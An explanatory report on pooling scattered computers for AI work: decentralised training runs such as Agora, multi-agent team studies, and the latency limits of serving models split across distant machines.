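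### Agora and smaller machines

Agora, built by the company Pluralis Research, avoids the memory problem by giving each machine only part of the model. Between 14 May and 23 June 2026, Pluralis used it to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Outside contributors supplied 330 machines in total, but no more than about 60 at a time.

Agora uses pipeline parallelism, with the model's layers split into seven stages and several machines holding a copy of each stage. A coordinating program sends each piece of text through one machine per stage, then goes back through the same machines in reverse order so that each can calculate corrections to its own layers. Faster machines get more text, and the program skips any that stop responding.

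For each 4,096-token piece of text, a machine has to send 5,120 numbers per token to the next stage, or 671 megabits in total. Sending that at 200 megabits per second would take 3.4 seconds, while a typical contributor's machine needed only 0.28 seconds for its share of the computing. Pluralis therefore designed the model so that about 51 numbers per token were enough to reconstruct the full set. This made the data about 100 times smaller and cut the sending time to roughly 0.03 seconds.

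The copies of each stage also have to stay similar. Every 20 steps, the machines in a stage average 5% of their parameters while training continues, so each parameter is averaged once every 400 steps.

The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second. For the same rated computing power, it was 63% as fast as a standard training setup on H100s. Its prediction error was slightly higher than that of a comparison run in a single cluster. The comparison covered less than half the training. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison measures the effect of scattering the machines but not of compressing the data.

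Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many left at once, around step 40,000, the error rose briefly, then fell again without intervention. In separate tests on a smaller model, learning slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of machines completed the averaging.

Avraham and colleagues also measured how connections affected contributors' output. Machines with the lowest latency processed an average of 98 pieces of text per minute, and those with the highest processed 58, about 40% fewer. Bandwidth above the required minimum of 200 megabits per second made no difference. Both results fit the design, because the compressed data takes little time to send but has to travel back and forth for every piece of text. Latency wasn't the only cause of the gap, though, since about half of the lowest-latency machines had L40S data-centre cards, which had the highest output, and none of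 the highest-latency machines had them.

The contributors' machines were more powerful than typical home computers. Each needed 80 GB of main memory and a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory, which only a few percent of gamers have. Half had more than 500 GB of main memory, so many were probably servers or powerful workstations.

Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power itself. Its 24 machines in the first and last stages provided 30% of the total. It had another 20 in the middle stages, and if those were equally powerful, the company provided more than half. Only Pluralis machines did the averaging, because a contributor who left at the wrong moment could have disrupted it for everyone.

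Of 612 would-be contributors to Agora, counted by internet address, 404 never got in, mostly because the run was full. Adding machines would have made the averaging slower and less reliable. Pluralis even declined to add its own machines to the slowest stage because more copies would have been more likely to diverge.

Larger models may suit this design better. Doubling a model's width doubles the data passed between stages but quadruples the computation within each, so machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting. But a larger model may also need more stages, and each extra stage adds a transfer over the internet.

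Agora also raises a question of ownership, because Pluralis wants to train models whose complete parameters no participant can obtain. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes the scheme. Contributors could charge for use of the model and share the income, which might pay for larger runs. But a reporter or auditor couldn't download such a model and run it privately, so they would depend on the network much as they now depend on a company.

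### The gap with the largest models

As a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

| Training run | Parameters | Operations | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agora | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | About 60 contributors' machines at a time, plus 44 from Pluralis |
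| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 sites |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 sites at a time |
| Marin | 535 billion, 23 billion used per token | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 11 linked systems with 72 chips each |

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest scattered runs had used about 1,000 times less computing than leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B is within the range Epoch gave for those runs. The computing used to train leading models had been growing about fivefold a year. If that continued, the gap would be closer to 5,000 times by December 2026.

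Scattered training has grown even faster, about twentyfold a year since 2020, and would catch up in five or six years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts they will. It thinks the technical problems are largely solvable but that organisers will struggle to gather enough machines. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That is roughly 40 times the training compute of Covenant-72B and similar to that of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

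Such a network would also be hard to regulate. Many proposals for overseeing AI assume that dangerous models can come only from large data centres, which governments can find. A training run spread over computers with thousands of owners would escape such rules, whether auditors or criminals organised it.

Developers outside the largest technology companies may not need computers from thousands of owners, however. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori gave Marin the computing for its 535-billion-parameter model, according to *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) by Open Athena, the organisation behind the run. The gift spared Marin a cost that only the largest technology companies can afford, according to *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey of the field. Open Athena expected pretraining to finish on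 1 December 2026. Soon after the start, Hall (2026) reported in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the run was going "almost boringly well" and that the team was documenting all of it in public.

One gift therefore paid for more than five times as much computing as Covenant-72B used. It also made the project dependent on one donor, whose fortune comes from selling chips to the leading AI companies. If open releases stopped, a cluster like Marin's would still be a more realistic way to pretrain a replacement than scattered machines, perhaps with several universities or governments sharing the cost. Scattered machines could help with the parts that divide easily, such as small test runs and the rollouts for later reinforcement learning. Marin's test runs used about 1% as much computing as its main run, or nearly as much as all of Agora's computing. Reinforcement learning would need far more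 rollouts than a single cluster might have time to produce.

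## Teams of agents working on one problem

Agents that share a goal mostly exchange short messages, and only when one of them has something to report, while machines that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data on a fixed schedule. The agents' work is easier to spread over the internet than training, but harder to divide than tasks that don't depend on each other.

### Tracing money through linked companies

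Suppose a reporter wants to know who ended up with the money a ministry paid a contractor. An agent looks up the contractor in a company register and finds its owners, its directors and the other companies they run. Different machines can look up those companies at the same time, because the lookups don't depend on each other. But no machine can look up a company until an earlier lookup has found its name.

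Say the trail has six layers, with 1, 4, 15, 60, 120 and 200 companies, and each lookup takes five minutes. One agent would need 33 hours for all 400. Twenty agents, working through one layer at a time, would need just under two hours. Two hundred agents would need half an hour, and adding more wouldn't help, because six lookups have to happen one after another.

Agents usually can't follow every lead. If each company led to five new ones, the tenth layer alone would contain nearly two million companies. Many links are also irrelevant, since one law firm may have registered thousands of unrelated companies at its own address. Someone has to choose which leads to follow, and the right choice can depend on what several agents have found. For example, one agent might find an unfamiliar director at a company in Cyprus and another might find the same person at a supplier in Delaware, but neither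 finding would look important until someone compared the two.

### The agent-scaling study

Researchers at Google and MIT tested when teams of agents do better than one agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, first compared 180 configurations, each a particular model organised in a particular way on one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). A revised version in 2026 covers 260 configurations and six benchmarks. The agents worked in five ways:

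- **Single agent:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** three agents work on the task without contact, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** a coordinator gives work to three agents and checks what they send back, for up to five rounds.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate the task for three rounds.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator directs the agents, who can also message each other.

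Kim and colleagues aimed to give every arrangement the same computing budget, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The table shows how the scores of two kinds of team differed from a single agent's.

| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
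| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The changes are relative, so the gain of 80.8% on financial analysis means the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Debate worked best for web research, with a gain of 9.2%. On the Minecraft tasks, all four kinds of team did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%. On average across all the benchmarks, teams made almost no difference (−0.3%).

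The financial questions were easy to divide. To analyse a merger, one agent read the news and regulatory announcements, another read company filings, and a third looked at the effect on operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. The financial benchmark is the closest of the six to tracing money, where agents can also search different records for the same investigation.

The Minecraft tasks had little work to divide. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team used three agents, but only the one that crafted the wall did necessary work. One of the others researched the recipe, and the other checked the inventory, which every agent could already see.

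### Why teams can do worse

When a team shares one token budget, each member has fewer tokens for reasoning than a single agent would. If a coordinator and three agents split 4,800 tokens equally, each gets 1,200, or about 900 words, and uses some of them for messages. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns per task, compared with 27.7 for centralised teams and 44.3 for hybrid ones.

A volunteer pool avoids some of this cost because each new machine brings its own computing power. Comparisons with equal token budgets fairly test whether a team uses its tokens well, but they don't show whether a pool with 20 times as many tokens would beat a single machine.

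Extra machines don't prevent a second problem, which is that messages leave things out. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain this with a result from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything an agent has read and worked out, and *M* the message it writes from *C*. Then:

information about *Y* in *C* ≥ information about *Y* in *M*

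A summary often leaves out evidence that was in the original material. An agent might read a 40-page filing and report only that a Cypriot company owns the contractor. If the filing also names a witness who signed another company's papers, the agent reading those papers won't learn of the connection.

Tran and Kiela compared single agents with teams of agents on questions that require linking several facts. When every arrangement had the same number of thinking tokens, a single agent did best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest. Some margins were narrow. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0% and debating teams 38.0%.

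The argument assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of everything it has read. Real models get worse at this as the text gets longer, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when that happens. If each of the 400 companies had 20 pages of records at 700 tokens a page, one agent would have to keep track of 5.6 million tokens, and several agents with good notes could easily do better.

The third problem is that one agent's mistake can mislead the others or end up in the final answer. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams, where nobody checked the answers, amplified errors 17.2 times, and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that errors caused, based on records of the runs, rather than how much more often teams failed. Single agents failed about 53% of the time, and teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often.

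But teams that checked their work through a coordinator or a debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6% more. Centralised teams also lost earlier facts less often, so a good coordinator can make up for some of the information that messages leave out.

The study's independent agents all contribute to one answer, and a mistake by any of them can spoil it. Independent tasks don't carry this risk. When a thousand computers sort letters, a mistake on one letter leaves the others unaffected. In the money example, if agents identified each link in a chain of ownership correctly 95% of the time, they would get a whole chain of six links right only 74% of the time. If checking raised the accuracy of each link to 99%, they would get the whole chain right 94% of the time.

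### How well the findings hold up

Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict how well a given arrangement will do. It explains about 37% of the variation in success among arrangements they held back for testing. A much simpler version that uses only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. Their detailed measures of coordination therefore add very little to the prediction, though the coordination problems they describe may still be real.

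The budgets may also have been less equal than intended. Single agents and centralised teams had almost the same average success rate, yet the paper reports about three times as many successes per token for single agents. Both results can be true only if the teams used many tokens that the matched budget left out, perhaps for messages. Some of the teams' gain on financial analysis might then come from extra computing, and their losses on Minecraft would look even worse.

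The main experiments used 2025 models that are old by now, such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kim and colleagues also tested three slightly newer models on web research. The best team beat a single agent with all three, by 7% with GPT-5.2 and by about 40% with the two Gemini 3 models. However, the researchers' statistical model predicted that the hybrid arrangement would do best in all three cases, and it didn't in any of them.

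One of their rules is that teams tend to help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, and to hurt when it succeeds more often. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested this rule in a new setting, using about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations. The team had a coordinator who talked to the customer, an agent who used the database and an adviser on company policy. In the 13 comparisons that passed basic checks, the team did worse than a single agent 12 times and tied once. In the two cases where the rule clearly predicted a benefit, the team did worse by 13 and 22 percentage points.

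This team was seriously handicapped because the coordinator couldn't see which tools the database agent had. Only about a quarter of the coordinator's instructions to change the database went through exactly as written. The AI models were also fairly small, and a conversation with one customer has few parts to divide. The experiment is better evidence against teams in customer service than against teams in general, but it suggests that extra computing can't always make up for bad organisation. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

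A volunteer pool would probably have a few strong models and many weak ones, and Kim and colleagues tested some mixtures of this kind. On web research, a GPT-5 coordinator with workers running GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, scored 19%, compared with 34% when every agent ran GPT-5, so the strong coordinator didn't make up for the weak workers. When the agents debated instead, one GPT-5 agent and two GPT-5 nano agents scored 51%, about the same as three GPT-5 agents. But a similar debate among mixed Gemini models did worse than one using only the stronger model, so an organiser would need to test a particular mix before relying on it.

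### Agent teams in mathematics

Kim and colleagues tested teams of at most nine agents and found that gains faded or reversed as teams grew. Much larger teams have since succeeded in mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by dozens of agents. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and the agents had to write out a proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents with a shared database later produced such a proof again.

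This job suits a team because people already know the main steps of the proof. Mathematicians can break a long proof into smaller claims, called lemmas, and state each one exactly. An agent can then assume lemma 49 and work on lemma 50 before anyone has proved lemma 49. In the money example, by contrast, an agent can't look up a company until someone has found it.

Exact statements also reduce problems with messages between agents, because an agent needs only a lemma's statement to use it, not the proof. Errors spread less too, because Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, rejects a proof with a faulty step. But if a lemma turns out to be false, the work that relied on it may be wasted.

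*Turing Agent* (Hu, 2026) describes a system that divides proofs in this way and checks the pieces in parallel. One problem in theoretical computer science needed about a hundred separate claims. The system ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, the open-weight model from Echo's study of security flaws, so a university could plausibly run something similar on its own machines. In one test, it produced faithful translations for about 57–62% of the problems, meaning that the statements in Lean matched what the mathematician intended. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but it can't check whether the statement is faithful.

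Finding a new proof is harder to divide because nobody knows the steps in advance. In early December 2026, Google DeepMind released two papers in number theory, 261 pages in total. Every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how the class group, which measures this failure, behaves on average. According to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), mathematicians proved one case of the prediction in 1971 and then made no progress on the next case for 55 years. The longer paper proves the next case.

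Two systems of agents, Cogentic and Aletheia2, worked on the papers with one mathematician, Carlo Pagano. One of the two clearest divisions of the work was between the papers, which prove different results. The other was between finding the arguments and translating the main theorems into Lean, which Cogentic did. Dividing the work into such large pieces doesn't show that a thousand scattered machines could have found the main argument faster than a few.

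Separate problems are much easier to divide among sites. On 25 November, Google released six papers by Cogentic, on topics from number theory to game theory. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* that people contributed only the initial prompt. In principle, six sites could each have worked on one of the problems without communicating.

Agents can also divide the search for a proof by trying different approaches and criticising each other's attempts. Google (2026) reports that teams working this way for hours or days solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Most messages between the agents could be short, such as a warning that explains why an approach failed.

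### How often agents can exchange messages

Internet delay matters only if agents exchange messages very often. Let *t* be the time an agent works between messages and *d* the delay each time it waits for one. The share of its time that it loses is:

share lost = *d* / (*t* + *d*)

A message between distant homes might take 0.1 seconds, or a full second on a bad connection.

| Work between messages | Time lost with a 0.1-second delay | Time lost with a 1-second delay |
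|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 1 minute | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 10 seconds | 1% | 9% |
| 1 second | 9% | 50% |

Real teams seem to be well within the safe range. In a Google demonstration, 93 agents built a simple operating system in 12 hours. mcp.directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026) counts 15,314 requests to the AI model, or about 165 per agent. If each request had also required a 0.1-second wait for a message from another home, each agent would have waited about 17 seconds in total. Even if each agent had made all its requests within one hour, the waiting would have taken up less than 0.5% of that hour.

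Writing and reading messages takes longer than sending them. At 50 tokens per second, an agent needs four seconds to write a 200-token message, which is 40 times the network delay. Reading becomes a problem in large teams. If 1,000 agents each sent everyone a 200-token message every five minutes, each agent would have to read about 200,000 tokens every five minutes. A graphics card that reads 5,000 tokens per second would take 40 seconds to read them, and the agent would soon have more messages than it could keep track of. A shared database, like the one Anthropic's 1,000 agents used, lets each agent look up only what it needs.

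Slow machines can also cause far longer delays than the network does. An RTX 5090 generates tokens about four times as fast as an RTX 5060 Ti, so if every agent has to finish before the next round begins, the faster card is idle for three-quarters of the time. In the money example, the coordinator could avoid this by giving out each new lead as soon as it appears instead of waiting for the whole layer, but it might then send agents after some leads that a late result would have ruled out.

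Teamwork also requires more trust than separate tasks do. A volunteer who adds a false owner to a shared database could lead the whole team to investigate the wrong company, whereas mislabelling a letter spoils only that label. The organiser can require every link to cite an entry in a public register and have a second machine reread the entry, which takes much less work than the original search.

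Secrecy is harder, because a shared database shows every participant how the whole investigation is going. The reporter could keep the database on her own computer and send volunteers only the names to look up. But a volunteer given the name of a minister's brother-in-law might still guess what the story is about.

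## Live use of a model pooled over the internet

Agents in a team can tolerate a slow internet connection because they work for seconds or minutes between messages. Computers that share one copy of a model, however, have to exchange data for every token, so a slow connection delays each one. That delay may not matter for an overnight job, but it matters a great deal to a lawyer checking a witness's claim during a hearing, an organiser whose government is shutting down communications, or a security engineer whose network is under attack.

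Whether a pool can help these people depends mostly on whether one site can hold a full copy of the model. If it can, the question and the answer each cross the internet only once.

The longer the answer, the more speed a live user needs. *OpenTela* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that runs open-weight models for researchers in Switzerland. The median answer was 87 tokens long for ordinary models and 1,782 for reasoning models, which write out their working first. At 50 tokens per second, the ordinary answer takes about 2 seconds and the reasoning answer about 36 seconds. At 5 tokens per second, they take about 17 seconds and 6 minutes.

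### Splitting a model by layers

Prime Intellect's *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025) works out how fast a model can run when each machine holds some of the layers. With two machines, the first computes its layers and sends the results to the second. The second computes the remaining layers, picks a token and sends it back, because the first can't start on the next token without it. Each token therefore needs two transfers, or *N* transfers with *N* machines in a ring.

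Let *d* be the delay of each transfer, and let *T* be the total time that the machines spend computing one token. Then:

time per token = *N* × *d* + *T*

Even if the computing took no time at all, one answer could not grow faster than:

maximum speed = 1 / (*N* × *d*)

With a delay of 100 milliseconds, the limit is 5 tokens per second for two machines and 1.25 for eight. A single H100 could in theory generate 121 tokens per second with Llama 2 13B, an older open-weight model, so splitting that model between two distant H100s would make it at least 24 times slower.

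| Delay per transfer | 2 machines | 4 machines | 8 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 50 tokens per second | 25 | 12.5 |
| 30 milliseconds | 17 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| 100 milliseconds | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

Commercial services aim for at least 10 to 20 tokens per second. A pool could reach 10 if its machines were in neighbouring cities, but not if they were on different continents. Delay here means one-way delay, which is roughly half of what an ordinary ping test reports.

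The machines can also work on many answers at once. If eight machines with 100-millisecond delays process a batch of 64 answers, they can produce up to 80 tokens per second in total. That might be acceptable for sorting letters, but each user still gets only 1.25 tokens per second and waits four minutes for a 300-token answer.

The formula also leaves out the time needed to send large amounts of data, which matters most for long prompts. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, split a 30-billion-parameter model between machines and found that each transfer for a batch of 32 answers was 416 KB, or 13 KB per token. If the lawyer gives such a model 20 pages of transcript, at 700 tokens per page, the first machine has to send the second about 182 MB, although the text is only about 70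 KB. That transfer takes 15 seconds at 100 megabits per second.

### Splitting within layers

Tensor parallelism, which splits the arithmetic inside each layer, is much worse suited to the internet. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) counts up to four points in each layer where the machines must combine their results before continuing. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers, so each token can require up to 320 exchanges.

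Neighbouring chips in a data centre can send each other a message in about a microsecond, so 320 exchanges between two of them take less than a millisecond. At 100 milliseconds per exchange, the same 320 exchanges would take 32 seconds for each token, and an 87-token answer would take about 46 minutes. Some models need only two exchanges per layer, but they would still take 16 seconds per token.

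In *DESERVE*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried tensor parallelism between data centres on opposite sides of the United States. The software stopped with an error, and they suspect the delay was too long or the bandwidth too low. Systems that share a model over the internet therefore usually split it by layers.

### Why adding machines rarely helps

More machines have more memory for KV caches, so a pool can work on more answers at once. But each machine also adds a transfer. If one machine can handle a batch of *B* answers, and *N* machines can handle *N* × *B*, their total output is:

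throughput = *N* × *B* / (*N* × *d* + *T*)

One machine produces tokens at a rate of *B*/*T*. The pool does better only if (*N* − 1) × *T* is greater than *N* × *d*. With many machines, this means *T*, the computing time for a token, has to exceed *d*, the delay of one transfer. Prime Intellect says the computing often takes less than 20 milliseconds, while the delay over public networks is often longer.

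The table assumes that one machine can handle ten answers and that computing a token takes 20 milliseconds.

| Machines | Total tokens per second, 5 ms delay | Total tokens per second, 100 ms delay | Speed of each answer, 100 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 |
| 2 | 667 | 91 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 95 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 1,333 | 98 | 1.2 |

With the longer delay, going from two machines to eight raises total output by only 7% and makes each answer take almost four times as long. Eight separate replicas would produce 4,000 tokens per second.

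A model that doesn't fit on one machine has to be split, and adding another machine can help a lot when the model only just fits. A 40 GB model on two 24 GB cards leaves 8 GB for KV caches, while a third card raises that to 32 GB, enough for four times as many answers at once. Total output would rise, but each user would get tokens more slowly.

A test of BloomBee, Chen and colleagues' system, suggests that using fewer machines can be faster. Moving the KV cache from graphics memory to main memory let BloomBee run a model on two GPUs instead of three. Over 20-megabit connections, this raised total output by about 22%.

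A pool can also avoid idle time by keeping several batches in progress, so that a machine works on one while another is in transit. Prime Intellect argues that this doesn't help when GPU memory limits how many answers can be generated at once, because a small batch takes about as long to process as a large one. DeServe, a system by Wu and colleagues, gets around this limit by moving KV caches to main memory while the GPU works on other batches, which leaves room for large batches.

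With a 58-millisecond delay between the east and west of the United States, total output from vLLM, a standard program for running models, fell from 89 tokens per second to 37. DeServe produced 434, compared with 445 within one region, and still produced 443 with a simulated delay of 256 milliseconds. These results don't make sharding any better for the lawyer, because each token still had to pass through the whole chain of computers. Wu and colleagues built DeServe for work that can wait.

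### Petals, Parallax and BloomBee

Petals, introduced in 2022, showed that volunteers could run a large model together over the internet. Each volunteer's computer held some layers of a model such as BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. *PARALLAX* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) credits Petals as a pioneer but says that it lacked an overall plan for placing layers and directing requests, so slow machines could hold up fast ones.

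Parallax is a system meant for live use. It first divides the layers so that each copy of the model uses as few machines as possible, all in the same region. The machines then publish their speeds and delays every second or two. When a request arrives, Parallax chooses the fastest chain of machines that includes every layer, even if this means combining parts of different copies.

Tong and colleagues tested Parallax on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, using five RTX 5090s and two RTX 4090s. In the most favourable comparison, Parallax completed 0.40 requests per second, compared with 0.11 for HexGen, an earlier system. The average improvement was 1.58-fold. The team calls the machines volunteer nodes, but they were in data centres with an average delay of 10 milliseconds between them, so volunteers at home might well get worse results.

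The test doesn't clearly show how long a user would wait. In one comparison, the paper gives average response times of 37.6 milliseconds for Parallax and 69.7 for HexGen. Reading the model's 64 GB of 16-bit parameters at an RTX 5090's speed takes about 36 milliseconds per token, so a whole answer can't take only 37.6 milliseconds. The unit may be a misprint for seconds. By the formula, three RTX 5090s with 10-millisecond delays would need about 66 milliseconds per token, or 15 tokens per second, which would be fast enough for live use.

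BloomBee is designed for work that can wait, such as processing large sets of documents. Chen and colleagues ran LLaMA-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on an A100 in California and two gaming cards, one in New Jersey and one in Canada. With 32 answers in progress, BloomBee generated 108 tokens per second, or about 3.4 per answer, compared with a total of 89 for Petals. At BloomBee's speed, the median answer from an ordinary model in the Swiss service would take 26 seconds, and the median reasoning answer would take nearly nine minutes.

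Most of the gain came from dividing the batch so that machines could compute while data was in transit. This raised output to 105 tokens per second, and compressing the data added another 3. In a separate test with three RTX 5090s in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, sending data took 57% of the running time, compared with 18% inside a data centre.

Chen, Tong and their colleagues used models in these tests that were small enough to run without splitting. At 4 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 to 20 GB and fits on a single RTX 5090. Each of the five RTX 5090s in the Parallax test could therefore have run its own replica, with some loss of quality.

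### Drafting tokens ahead

With speculative decoding, a sharded model can produce more than one token per trip. A small model on the user's computer drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all together. If the large model accepts three tokens per trip on average, the maximum speed triples. For two machines with 100-millisecond delays, that raises it from 5 to 15 tokens per second.

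The drawback is that the machines have to send data for every drafted token, including the ones the large model rejects. If each of 32 answers has 16 drafted tokens, a transfer grows from 416 KB to about 6.7 MB. At 250 megabits per second, sending it takes 213 milliseconds instead of 13.

BloomBee reduces the extra data by discarding about 60% of the drafts after the first machine has processed them. Chen and colleagues tested this version by limiting the connection speed within one cluster:

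| Connection speed | Total tokens per second, no drafting | Total tokens per second, with drafting |
|---|---|---|
| 45 gigabits per second | 104 | 117 |
| 500 megabits per second | 102 | 103 |
| 250 megabits per second | 95 | 75 |

Drafting slowed generation by about a fifth on the slowest of these connections. But the test generated 32 answers at once, and limiting the connection speed doesn't reproduce the delay between distant cities. For one user, 16 drafted tokens total 208 KB, which takes 7 milliseconds to send at 250 megabits per second. Avoiding even one 100-millisecond transfer would more than make up for that. Drafting could therefore help a single live user on the same connection where it slows a large batch.

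### Sending whole requests to replicas

If a site has a complete replica of the model, distance matters much less. Suppose the replica writes 50 tokens per second and messages take 100 milliseconds each way. The first token arrives 0.2 seconds later than it would from a computer in the same room. The rest still follow at 50 per second, because the replica doesn't have to wait for one token to reach the user before it writes the next.

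OpenTela, the software behind the Swiss service, pools computers in this way. Each machine keeps a list of which models are running where. A public entry point receives each request and forwards it to a machine that runs the requested model and whose owner the user has approved. In a test with the entry point in Frankfurt and the model in Switzerland, this routing added about 3.5 milliseconds to the wait for the first token.

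The service has run for over 22 months and handled 13 million requests from more than 1,000 researchers, using 142 models. This is strong evidence that separately managed clusters can answer live requests together. It is weaker evidence that computers with scattered owners can do the same, because the main deployment uses three parts of one supercomputer, with delays of less than a millisecond between them.

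Mesh LLM, free software linked to the payments company Block, is closer to what a group of friends or small offices could use. According to McKelvey (2026), it can run a model on the user's own machine, send a request to another machine that has the model loaded, or split a model that is too big for any one machine. McKelvey writes for the maker of iroh, the networking software that Mesh LLM uses.

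Mesh LLM never splits a model that fits on one machine. When it splits a model by layers, it excludes machines whose round-trip delay exceeds 80 milliseconds. By the formula, two machines at that limit could produce at most 12.5 tokens per second, but real software can be much slower. According to Block, an earlier version needed 558 round trips per token, which the developers cut to 8. If those 8 ran in sequence at 80 milliseconds each, a token would take 0.64 seconds.

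For mixture-of-experts models, Block describes another option, in which each machine holds the shared parts of the model and some of its experts, and answers requests alone. This removes the traffic between machines but may make answers worse, because each machine lacks some of the experts.

Pooling replicas also helps with sudden demand. Yao and colleagues found that use of one model peaked at 88 times its average. A hundred small organisations that each need a model for a few minutes a week could share a few replicas, as long as they didn't all need them at once. But a shutdown or a widespread cyberattack could cause that, so a pool for emergencies needs more spare capacity than its average use would require.

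### A small model nearby or a large one spread out

Suppose eight people each have an RTX 5090. They could each run Qwen 3.8 27B at 4 bits and get up to about 105 tokens per second. Or they could combine their 256 GB of graphics memory to run one model with perhaps 400 billion parameters at 4 bits. With delays of 100 milliseconds between computers, the large model would generate at most 1.25 tokens per second without drafting.

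In the four minutes the large model needs to write 300 tokens, a small one could write about 25,000 and use them to try several approaches or check its work. This might be enough for a calculation or a search through documents the user supplies. The extra tokens would help less with a question about an obscure law that the small model never learned, and a slow answer from the large model could then be worth the wait.

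The choice also depends on how far apart the machines are. With delays of 10 milliseconds, the same eight machines could produce up to 12.5 tokens per second, making the larger model much more attractive. Compressing the model can also help, because using fewer machines means fewer transfers. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB at 16 bits and needs about eight 24 GB cards, but at 4 bits it takes up 35 GB and could fit on two. With 100-millisecond delays, going from eight machines to two would raise the limit from 1.25 tokens per second to 5.

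Sharding the strongest open-weight models across homes is too slow for live use. Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill the memory of 44 RTX 5090s, and with 100-millisecond delays between homes, each token would take at least 4.4 seconds. Even with 10-millisecond delays, the limit would be 2.3 tokens per second, about as fast as Yune and colleagues ran a 27-billion-parameter model on an ordinary desktop. Outsiders would do better to send their requests to a university that hosts a replica.

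### When a machine drops out

A sharded model stops if any machine holding a necessary part of it leaves. Suppose each home computer leaves at random, once every four hours on average. If eight machines take four minutes to produce a 300-token answer, the chance that at least one leaves before they finish is about 12%. A replica on one RTX 5090 would finish in three seconds, and the chance of losing it in that time is about 1 in 5,000. Kimi on 44 machines with 100-millisecond delays between them would need 22 minutes, and the answer would fail 98% of the time unless the pool could recover from losing a machine.

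Recovery takes time because the missing machine's part of the KV cache is gone. A replacement has to load the right layers, and the pool has to reprocess the prompt and the answer so far. When a machine leaves, Parallax sends later requests through other machines. If the remaining machines don't hold every layer between them, it divides the whole model again. Tong and colleagues report that planning a new division takes less than 10 milliseconds even with 256 GPUs, but the machines also have to load their new layers, which could take much longer.

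Replicas are easier to replace. Yao and colleagues repeatedly shut down machines at random in a system with up to 64 GPUs, and users saw no errors because OpenTela sent failed requests to other machines. This works smoothly only if the user receives the answer all at once. If the words appear as the model generates them, OpenTela can't easily continue on another machine, because the second machine might produce a differently worded answer. The user's program then has to send the request again, which delays the answer by a few seconds if a fast replica is nearby.

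The pool also needs a spare replica that is already running. If a model's only server goes offline, Mesh LLM's standby machines take up to about a minute to detect the loss. If a machine then has to download a 17 GB model, that takes another 23 minutes on a 100-megabit connection.

### Hearings, shutdowns and attacks

The lawyer can avoid much of the problem by preparing in advance. A pool could summarise and index the case file overnight, so that answering a question during the hearing requires only a few relevant pages. A laptop with a good graphics card could then answer within seconds. If the laptop is too weak, a replica at the law firm could answer instead, which also keeps confidential papers off strangers' machines. Each answer should cite the page it relies on, because the lawyer has little time to catch a mistake.

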